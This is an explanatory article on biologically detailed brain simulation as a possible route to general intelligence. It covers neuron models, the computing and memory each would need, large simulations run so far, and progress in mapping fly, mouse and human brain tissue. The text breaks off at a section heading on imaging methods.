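# Biologically detailed brain simulation as a route to general intelligence: feasibility, failure modes and their probabilities

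## What a brain simulation is and what would count as success

A brain simulation is a computer model of the activity of neurons and synapses over time. Neuroscientists mostly build such models to study brains and brain diseases. Some researchers also see them as a possible route to general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform most human cognitive tasks at about human level. Human brains have that ability, so a sufficiently accurate model of one should have it too. Researchers do not yet know how accurate the model must be, whether anyone can build it, or how an attempt might fail.

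The modern discussion goes back to a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 and the report that followed it, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The report divides the task into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a software model and running the model. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed the plan's assumptions and called the report a first draft. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed the subject again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation.

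"Brain emulation" is a stricter term than "brain simulation". An emulation is faithful enough to reproduce the behaviour of the brain its builders copied. Both reports use "simulation" only for models that match outward results but not internal processes. In ordinary use, the word covers any running model of neurons, faithful or not.

### Neurons, synapses and biological detail

A neuron is a cell that maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels open and close to let charged atoms through, and the voltage depends on which channels are open. When the voltage passes a threshold, many channels open in a burst and produce a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where the spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's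 voltage. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole populations of neurons respond.

Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think it underlies learning. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. A human connectome would cover about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with help from an AI model.

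"Biologically detailed" is a matter of degree. At the bottom of the scale stands the unit of an ordinary artificial neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

It has no voltage, no spikes and no time. The idea descends from a model of the neuron by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which as biology is "complete rubbish", in the words of the science historian Matthew Cobb in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A point neuron adds time. It still has no spatial structure, but its voltage V rises with the input current I and leaks back towards a resting value:

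τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away and R how strongly the current moves it. When V crosses a threshold the model records a spike and resets. A Hodgkin-Huxley model computes the spike itself from the currents through the channels:

C · dV/dt = I(t) − Σ gₖ · (V − Eₖ)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, gₖ is how open the channels of type k are at that moment, and Eₖ is the voltage at which current through them stops. Each gₖ changes with the voltage and needs its own equations. A multi-compartment model divides the cell's branches into many pieces and solves these equations for each piece, with current flowing between neighbours. A cortex model that Henry Markram and colleagues published in 2015 averaged about 20,000 differential equations per neuron, according to *What more compute does for brain-like models*, a forum post on how far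 extra computing power could take brain simulation.

Adding detail to a model takes more computing power and changes how the model can go wrong. According to the same post, each added detail is another thing the modeller may have got wrong, but leaving a detail out risks losing something that matters.

Deep learning, which produced the leading AI systems of 2026, uses the simple unit without the biological detail. A large language model such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude starts from random weights, which a training algorithm adjusts over huge amounts of text until the model predicts the next word well. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a lay companion to the 2025 report, acknowledges that such models already surpass people in many cognitive tasks. A brain simulation instead takes its structure from measurements of tissue, which only a few thousand laboratories produce. It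 will probably be the slower route to general intelligence. The Allen Institute's *How Far Are We From Human Brain Simulation* (2026) puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away", while the LessWrong post predicts general AI by other means within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. *What more compute does for brain-like models* concedes that brain simulation is the less efficient path, but argues that an obstacle that stops today's neural networks need not stop a simulated cortex.

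### Three projects under one name

Simulating a brain can mean copying one particular brain, building a generic human-like brain that then learns, or searching over brain-like designs until one works. These three projects need different data and fail in different ways.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes how to copy an individual brain: preserve it, slice it, image the slices finely enough to see synapses, and construct a model from the images. They judge the result by increasingly demanding criteria. An "individual brain emulation" shows activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills. A "social role-fit emulation" can also do a job that normally takes a person. In the limiting case, people who know the original cannot tell whether the original or the copy is answering them. A copy this good would be generally intelligent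 from the day it ran, because the original was. But the memories and skills are stored largely in that person's own wiring, so averages taken from other brains cannot supply them.

A generic brain simulation does not need any particular person's memories. Its counterpart on the ladder is the "species generic brain emulation", which shows the full range of human-typical behaviour and learning capacity without reproducing a specific individual. A successful simulation would start out knowing very little, like a newborn, and learn to do what people do over years of simulated experience.

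*What more compute does for brain-like models* sketches a simulation of half a human neocortex, about 13 billion neurons, trained for 15 years of biological time. It would scale up a cortex model like that of the Blue Brain Project, an effort begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The post argues that half should be enough because children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery can regain close to normal function. That evidence comes from living brains with intact development and plasticity, so it supports the smaller size only if the simulation reproduces both correctly.

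The success of a generic brain simulation depends almost entirely on plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation copied from an adult might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes even if its synapses never changed, because the copied wiring already contains the adult's skills. A generic brain has to learn those skills, so with fixed synapses it would remain at the level of a newborn.

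Searching over designs relaxes the goal further. A computer generates many brain-like networks, runs each one, scores its behaviour, and keeps and varies the best, roughly as evolution did. The best network may have wiring that no animal ever had. The search succeeds if that network learns and performs most of what people can do, whether or not it resembles a human brain. Searching takes extra computing power because every rejected candidate has to be run too.

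Measures of biological realism are therefore a poor guide to whether any of these projects has reached general intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", whose requirements include a complete and verified connectome, multi-compartment neurons, plasticity that can grow and prune connections, and interacting neuromodulator systems. They add that a model can meet this baseline without being accurate. If its parameters were badly set, it might produce only noise. A generally intelligent system produced by a search might also lack most of the required features.

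Size is also a poor measure of success. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons for Asimov Press, describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can run a model of this size, but it provided almost no evidence about whether such a system could think. Dueweke (2025) reports a more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which its builders want to use to study disease.

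### The argument for feasibility

The case that some such project could work comes down to four premises.

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so by physical processes.
3. A computer can compute those processes closely enough to keep the ability, at a cost somebody could pay.
4. Researchers can obtain the detail the computation needs, by measuring it, inferring it or letting the simulation acquire it through learning.

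If all four premises hold, a generally intelligent brain simulation is possible. Nobody disputes that brains produce general intelligence, and few neuroscientists doubt that they do it physically. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the premises on computation and detail.

The list includes no premise that someone must first understand intelligence, and this is much of the route's appeal. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a modeller needs a full inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment. On their account, the simulation would reason and remember even if no one understood how those parts produce reasoning or memory. They add the qualification that without some understanding of function, nobody would know which data to collect or how to test the result.

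No model will predict a brain's activity spike by spike for long. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so two runs that start almost alike soon diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests that "closely enough" in the computation premise should mean that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, since people function despite that noise. The model would then do something the original brain might have done, though perhaps not what it did. The standard is looser still for a generic brain, because there is no original to match.

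A simulation also requires a level of description below which the modeller can ignore detail. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following its individual atoms because the large-scale behaviour is insensitive to small-scale detail, a property the roadmap calls scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting them requires simulating even the smallest eddies. If brains have scale separation at, say, the level of synapses and membrane currents, a simulation at that level can work. If they lack it all the way down to molecules, the project is probably hopeless on any affordable computer. One worrying piece of evidence is that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's sensory decision. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on the ethics of copying minds, says nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is sufficient to explain how a human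 brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to find the answer by trial and error, simulating small neural systems at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the living tissue.

Each step of an actual project tests one or both of these premises. Choosing a level of detail and estimating the computation it requires tests the premise about computing. Measuring a brain, and then choosing values for whatever nobody could measure, tests the premise about detail. Simulating a worm or a fly can test both together, because their connectomes have been mapped and their nervous systems are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Getting the simulation to learn tests both again over months and years of simulated time. Copying a brain depends most on measurement, building a generic brain on the rules of plasticity, and running a search on the supply of computing power.

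### Objections in principle

Some critics hold that no ordinary computer could do what a brain does, however detailed the simulation. Roger Penrose, the best known of them, argues that the mind depends on quantum effects that no algorithm can reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. They cite estimates that the relevant quantum states would decay within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times faster than neurons operate. Defenders of Penrose's idea answer that some mechanism may protect those states for longer. If they are right, a simulation would need a quantum computer and a different way of scanning the brain.

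Digital computers can represent the brain's analogue signals as precisely as needed. Each extra bit adds about 6 decibels to the ratio of signal to rounding error, so 16 bits give about 96 decibels, or about 65,000 to 1. In recordings of the brain's electrical fields, signals vary by millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio nearer 100 to 1. Precision far below the noise is unlikely to matter. Randomness is not a major obstacle either, because a program can add as much noise as it needs.

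The roadmap rates it "very unlikely" that a simulation would need quantum or analogue computing, which seems right. The possibility still deserves a small probability because non-computable physics would make copying, the generic brain and the search all fail. It would also be hard to recognise. Sandberg and Bostrom say the main sign might be a long run of failures with no other explanation.

The objection that a brain needs a body matters more in practice. Brains develop and work inside bodies, which supply sensation, movement, hormones and nutrients. In a 1966 study cited in the roadmap, people deprived of sensory input or movement showed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, and there is no reason to expect a faithful simulation to do better. Sandberg and Bostrom propose simulating a body and its surroundings too, or connecting the model to a robot. They expect this to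 be a modest addition because the spinal cord has about one neuron for every 10,000 in the brain, and the body's chemistry involves perhaps 2,500 compounds whose levels mostly change slowly.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system needs a link between its internal states and the things they represent, but does not need a body. It concedes, however, that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent artificial world is hard to build. This matters most for a generic brain, which would have to spend its childhood in whatever world its makers could provide. Schons notes that no one has yet connected a simulated rodent brain to a simulated rodent body.

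Whether a brain simulation would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be generally intelligent. *Replication Ethics* observes that a working emulation of a human brain need not be conscious, unless one already accepts functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind. A conscious emulation also need not be the same person as the original. The roadmap gives each matter its own level, "mind emulation" and "personal identity emulation", but does not examine them. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, interviewed one of the workshop's participants and defined success as social role-fit for this reason. General intelligence is likewise a matter of what a system can learn and do. Consciousness would bear on it only if conscious experience steered behaviour by some non-physical means, which would contradict the premise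 that brains work by physical processes. In that case the simulation's behaviour would fall short, and its builders could see the failure without first settling what experience is.

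## Choosing the level of detail and costing the computation

Anyone who builds a brain simulation has to decide which parts of a neuron to include. A simulation with too little detail may lack something that intelligence depends on, but adding detail may make it too slow to learn in the time available. The candidate levels of detail differ by many orders of magnitude in the amount of computation they need.

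The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The computing requirements below are for a simulation that runs in real time, unless another speed is given. For scale, the supercomputer El Capitan reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### Point neurons and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons

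The simplest point neuron in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It represents when a cell fires and how its inputs add up and fade, but omits the ion channels, the shape of the spike and the cell's branches. It cannot produce the rapid bursts of spikes seen in many real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. A model by Eugene Izhikevich adds a variable for the cell's recovery after a spike and can imitate bursting and several other firing patterns. It needs little more computation with coarse time steps, but accurate versions need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond.

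A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron keeps the ion channels, and with them the shape of the spike. In its basic form the model still treats the cell as a single point. A standard figure for its cost is 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, within the range of "a few hundred to well over a thousand" that Zanichelli and colleagues give. For a whole human brain the sum is:

1,200 FLOP per millisecond × 1,000 = 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron

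1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s × 86 × 10⁹ neurons ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

In theory, El Capitan could do about 17 times that much arithmetic. But this estimate covers only the neurons' own equations. It leaves out the synapses, which often take more computation, and any changes to the network from experience.

### Neurons with branches

Point models omit a neuron's dendritic branches, where some of its computation seems to happen. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can trigger a local spike there, and spikes can also travel back from the cell body into the branches. Multi-compartment models can reproduce both effects.

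The computation required depends on the number of compartments per neuron. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, suggests that two to five are enough in many situations. Zanichelli and colleagues use five in their more complex scenario and estimate that a mouse neuron needs up to 4 million FLOP/s. They also say that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per cell.

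The Blue Brain cortex model is one of this kind. The 2015 version by Markram and colleagues reconstructs about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Its neurons have realistic branches with ion channels placed along them, and they fall into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. The model leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical contacts between neurons, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity. A larger version adds plasticity and has 219,000 neurons, 872 million synapses and 99.5 million compartments, or about 450 compartments per neuron.

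According to one account, running the model requires the computer to solve 600 million equations for every 25 milliseconds of biological time. The unit should almost certainly be microseconds. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a 25-millisecond step would miss it, and the default step in NEURON, the simulation program behind the model, is 0.025 milliseconds. The error understates the computation required by a factor of 1,000.

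The corrected time step gives 40,000 steps per second. With 20,000 equations per neuron, each neuron needs 8 × 10⁸ equation updates per second. If an update takes ten FLOP, which is only a guess, simulating one neuron takes about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation offers a check on this. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it with multi-compartment neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, give the run's speed as an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, on 145,728 computing nodes, for 9 million neurons. Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, reports that each simulated second took about 32 seconds. That is a personal blog, so the timing needs some caution. Together the figures give:

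7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ÷ (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron per simulated second

The two estimates agree to within a factor of about three. At roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, a human brain at this level of detail would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 times the Hodgkin-Huxley total.

### Molecules, and the range as a whole

The next level of detail below compartments is the chemistry inside the cell. A model can track the concentrations of metabolites and proteins, the states of protein complexes or, at the extreme, individual atoms. Atom-by-atom simulation, known as molecular dynamics, shows how a channel lets particular charged atoms through. It usually covers picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while channels open and molecules bind over milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a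 useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to contribute indirectly, by supplying better parameter values for simpler models.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that simulating a human brain requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as a spiking network and 10²² FLOP/s if neurons are modeled as compartments with ion channels. Adding metabolism raises the requirement to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and tracking how protein complexes are distributed through each cell raises it to 10³⁰.

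| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000–40,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | up to 4 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hundreds of compartments, many channels | about 10¹⁰ | about 10²¹ |
| Chemistry inside the cell (roadmap) | – | 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ |

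Carlsmith's best-known figure is much lower than most of these. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. But he is estimating the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks with the right software. A builder who copies biology does not have that software and has to simulate every process that might matter, including those that turn out not to. So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of what intelligence might need at its most efficient, and it would be a mistake to use it as the requirement for a detailed simulation.

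### The bill for a simulated childhood

A simulation that has to learn needs years of biological time. One proposal is to train half a human neocortex, 13 billion neurons, for 15 simulated years (4.73 × 10⁸ seconds). Its author estimated that this would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with simple spiking neurons, about ten times the compute used to train the 2020 language model GPT-3. The author would raise the estimate another tenfold because simple neurons may be a poor substitute for real ones, and because the benchmark networks had too few synapses.

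The estimate for Blue Brain neurons is much less reliable. After a reader questioned the figure in the comments, the author corrected it to 3.82 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per neuron per simulated second, which is several hundred thousand times the 10¹⁰ that the equations and the Fugaku run suggest. The number appears to come from a benchmark in which 2,048 nodes of an IBM supercomputer took 2,000 seconds to simulate 219,000 neurons. It assumes that the machine ran at peak speed throughout, although brain simulations use only a small part of that speed. It also assumes that the benchmark covered a thousandth of a second of biological time, which the author marked with a question mark. If the run covered a full second, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000. Even after the correction, the formula wrongly multiplies by 1.3 billion neurons, when half a neocortex has 13 billion.

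With the right number of neurons, the author's figure gives about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP for the whole childhood. Using 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron per second instead gives:

10¹⁰ × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 4.73 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is still out of reach of today's machines. Seventy-five El Capitans running at full speed would need 15 years. But the two estimates differ by more than five orders of magnitude, which is larger than the gap between a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and a Blue Brain one. Anyone using such figures to forecast when brain simulation will become affordable should check the benchmark first.

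### Synapses, memory and messages

The estimates so far have mostly counted neurons. A human brain has over 100 trillion synapses, and most simulators update everything at a fixed time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. Even at one FLOP per synapse per step, the synapses would need 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the Hodgkin-Huxley estimate for all the neurons.

An event-driven program avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, say that cortical neurons fire up to about ten times a second. At that rate, a synapse would need ten updates a second instead of 10,000. The amount of computation then depends on the network's average firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier simulation of cat visual cortex, with 1.6 billion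 neurons, that ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing. The saving is smaller for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons because the program has to keep computing their continuously changing voltages between spikes.

The arithmetic is often easier than holding the whole network in memory, reading it quickly enough and passing spikes between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), which would fit in El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory. A cellular model of a human brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would need far more, by one estimate 100 petabytes, and the program would have to go through all of it at every time step.

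At 40,000 steps per second, that means moving 4 × 10²¹ bytes for each second of brain activity. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, can read its fastest memory at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second across the whole machine. The model does not fit into that memory, but even if it did, moving this much data would take more than six hours per simulated second.

This problem has been getting worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. In their comparison, El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

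Spikes are hard to communicate efficiently because they are small and go to many places. In the LineShine simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent individually, such messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Each process also had to reach about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were heading the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, the computer could also deliver it in the background before it was due. Their scheme improved overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard methods.

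Even so, the run sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If that is typical, a machine needs a peak arithmetic speed about 100 times higher than a simple count of operations suggests.

Some of the savings also work only for a brain that does not learn. Feng and colleagues offer a way to avoid storing synapses. The wiring is random and fixed, so the program can regenerate a neuron's connections from a stored seed whenever that neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a compressed index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But a seed cannot recreate a synapse that has changed with experience, so a simulation that learns has to store its synapses. At four bytes each, the strengths of 100 trillion synapses take up 400 terabytes, and the program must also store each synapse's target and the variables its plasticity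 rule uses.

The published estimates of the computation required have a similar gap. Zanichelli and colleagues omit long-term plasticity from both of their scenarios and say that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. A simulation that could develop general intelligence would need more computation, and nobody can say how much more until someone establishes which plasticity rules it needs.

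### What has been run

The largest simulations use simple neurons, and the detailed ones are much smaller.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | point | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Fudan University, 2024 | point | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 2 minutes |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | point | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | about 15 seconds |
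| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | multi-compartment | over 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 seconds |
| Human brain on LineShine, 2026 | point | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

The macaque and mouse simulations have almost the same number of synapses, so comparing them shows how much computation detail requires. Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model, which covers a small patch of each of 32 visual areas, on 32 graphics processors. The mouse model needed more than 145,000 of Fugaku's nodes and ran about half as fast. The comparison is rough because the machines and programs differ, but most of the difference comes from what each simulation computes inside a neuron.

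RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute behind the K computer, said that the neurons in its simulation were randomly connected and that the run, a test of software, was not meant to yield new insight into the brain.

The network most often mentioned in connection with JUPITER, a German supercomputer, was not run at full size in the study that described it. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the team had shown a network could be scaled up and run there, matching the cerebral cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The paper by Golosio and colleagues gives those numbers as an extrapolation. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about a ninetieth of the neurons and a fortieth of the synapses. It ran on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer.

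For larger sizes, the researchers did a dry run. Four processes on a single node each built their share of a huge network as though thousands of other processes existed, and the researchers recorded the memory and time this took. Because no neuron fired in these tests, they are good evidence that the network would fit in memory but weaker evidence about how fast it would run. "Matching" the cortex is also a generous description. By the paper's estimate, 3.5 × 10¹³ connections is about 10% of those in the human cortex, so 10¹⁴ would be less than a third. The test network's wiring is also fully random, unlike the cortex's.

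Feng and colleagues have since gone further on LineShine, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. They report that the main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but not how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so readers can't work out how far it was from real time. They left out plasticity because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

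### Too coarse or too fine

The neurons in a model that is too coarse may still fire at realistic rates and produce familiar rhythms, so the problem appears only when someone tries to teach the model. Its performance levels off, and more neurons or more training do not help. Adding the missing detail would help, but nobody knows which detail that is. Wrong parameters or a wrong learning rule would produce much the same result, so researchers are unlikely to learn the cause from a failed run.

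Comparing a detailed model with a simplified version can catch some of these mistakes with little computation. If both produce the same outputs from the same inputs, the extra detail was not needed for that behaviour. But a short test can mislead, because a detail that makes no difference over one second of activity may still be essential to learning over weeks. Neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that act more slowly than ordinary transmitters, are a plausible example of a detail that short simulations would tend to make seem unnecessary.

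An overly detailed model fails more predictably, because its builders can time a small piece of the simulation and multiply. At the speed reported for the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, 15 years of experience would take 480 years to compute. At the Fudan simulation's speed, it would take 1,800 years. Even a real-time simulation would need 15 years for each attempt, and the builders would probably need many attempts. In practice, they respond by simulating and publishing only seconds of activity. The failure is then easy to overlook, because the simulation works and nobody has tried to make it learn.

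Better hardware can make an overly detailed model practical to run, though this may take a long time. If the trends above continue, arithmetic will become 100 times faster in a little over eight years, but the same improvement would take about 20 years for memory bandwidth and 27 for the links between chips. Better hardware can't fix a model that lacks an essential mechanism. This is a reason to err on the side of detail in small test systems, where the extra computation is manageable, and to simplify only after finding out what can be left out. It is a weak argument for building the most detailed human-scale model that a budget allows, because the same budget must also cover learning.

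### Two readings of the large runs

The people closest to this work disagree about how much a simulation's size proves. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the Fugaku simulation, is optimistic. "This shows the door is open," he says in *Brain simulation*, an article in the biotechnology news outlet GEN, adding that such simulations are feasible given enough computing power. In a statement from the University of Electro-Communications (2025), a partner in the project, he describes the long-term goal as models of whole brains, eventually human ones, with all the biological detail his institute is uncovering.

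Thomas Nowotny, of the University of Sussex, thinks size is the wrong measure. Tangermann quotes him as saying that "we can't make simulations of the brain" even if we can make simulations as large as a brain. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, argues that size still matters because large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones.

Arkhipov is right about the computing. In 2013, simulating about 2% as many neurons as a human brain has required one of the world's fastest supercomputers. By 2026, a machine could hold simplified versions of all the brain's neurons. The premise that a computer can carry out the calculation at an affordable cost now looks fairly safe for point neurons. Simulating neurons at Blue Brain's level of detail would still take several more orders of magnitude of computing power.

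Nowotny's objection concerns the inputs to the calculation, and the LineShine simulation supports it. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons are in each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connect. Within those limits, they drew synaptic strengths and delays at random. The spiking activity they show comes from 5,638 neurons in four blocks, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and human brain scans. They attribute much of the difficulty to missing data, since no existing method records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

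## Measuring a brain in enough detail

Researchers record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, then kill the animal and map the brain's wiring. Mapping destroys the brain, so they can't later record anything they missed.

### From a living animal to a wiring diagram

To record many neurons at once, laboratories mostly use calcium imaging. They give the neurons a fluorescent protein that brightens as calcium enters an active cell, and film the tissue through a microscope. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex this way, but calcium imaging usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to separate individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. The best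 recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Sessions last minutes to hours, usually with the animal's head clamped.

Such recordings show which neurons fire together. To learn which neurons make others fire, researchers use optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Modellers need both kinds of data, first to set a simulation's parameters and later to check its behaviour.

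After the animal's death, chemicals fix the tissue in place. Tracing the finest branches of neurons requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) only a few tens of nanometres across, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). An ordinary light microscope can't resolve details that small, so most projects use electron microscopes. Some laboratories cut the brain into thin sections and image each one. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which maps a female fruit fly's brain, reports similar accuracy for the two approaches.

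A map of the male fly's central nervous system shows the scale of the work. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and scanned and shaved each piece in turn, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, producing 160 trillion voxels, each 8 nanometres wide.

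Software then turns the images into neurons. One program fills in the narrow gaps between the pieces, as Michał Januszewski of Google explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Another starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards to everything that belongs to the same object. It can mistakenly split one neuron into fragments or merge two neurons into one. People have to find and repair these errors, a job called proofreading that took about 44 person-years for the male fly.

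In the last step, researchers label the neurons. Berg and colleagues sorted theirs into 11,691 types by shape and connections, and used software to predict from the images which transmitter each neuron releases. The software can only predict the transmitter because electron microscope images show membranes and synapses clearly but very little about which molecules are present.

### The maps that exist

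Complete synapse-level maps exist only for small animals. There are around ten for *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The map of the female fruit fly's brain came out in 2024, after Davi Bock's laboratory had taken 21 million images for it. It has about 140,000 neurons and, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*, 149 metres of wiring. The male fly's map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

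Only 40.1% of the connections in the "complete" male map have a proofread neuron at both ends, according to Berg and colleagues. Most of the others end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Reports of the map give either about 125 million connections or more than 300 million. The larger number is almost certainly the count of all 312 million receiving sites that the software detected, and 40.1% of that is 125 million. About 18% of the software's detections are false, and it misses about 19% of the real sites. If these losses are spread evenly across the brain, the relative strengths of the connections survive and a modeller can allow for the losses. If they affect some types of neuron more than others, a simulation will have a bias that its builders cannot see in the map.

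There is good evidence that the neurons themselves are right. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of them to a cell type in earlier fly maps, and had to revise about 4% of the neurons in the female map while doing so. In an earlier comparison of two fly maps, the share revised was over 44%.

Proofreading has also become much faster. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which describes a partial 2020 map, reports over 50 person-years of work for about 25,000 neurons, or at most 500 neurons per person-year. Proofreaders of the male fly map completed about 3,800 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of a proofread neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

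Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2016 the US government began a $100 million effort to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, according to The New York Times (2025). NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that the resulting map of visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and took more than 150 scientists over seven years. The map covers about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells are fully proofread.

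### Electron microscopes, swollen tissue and barcodes

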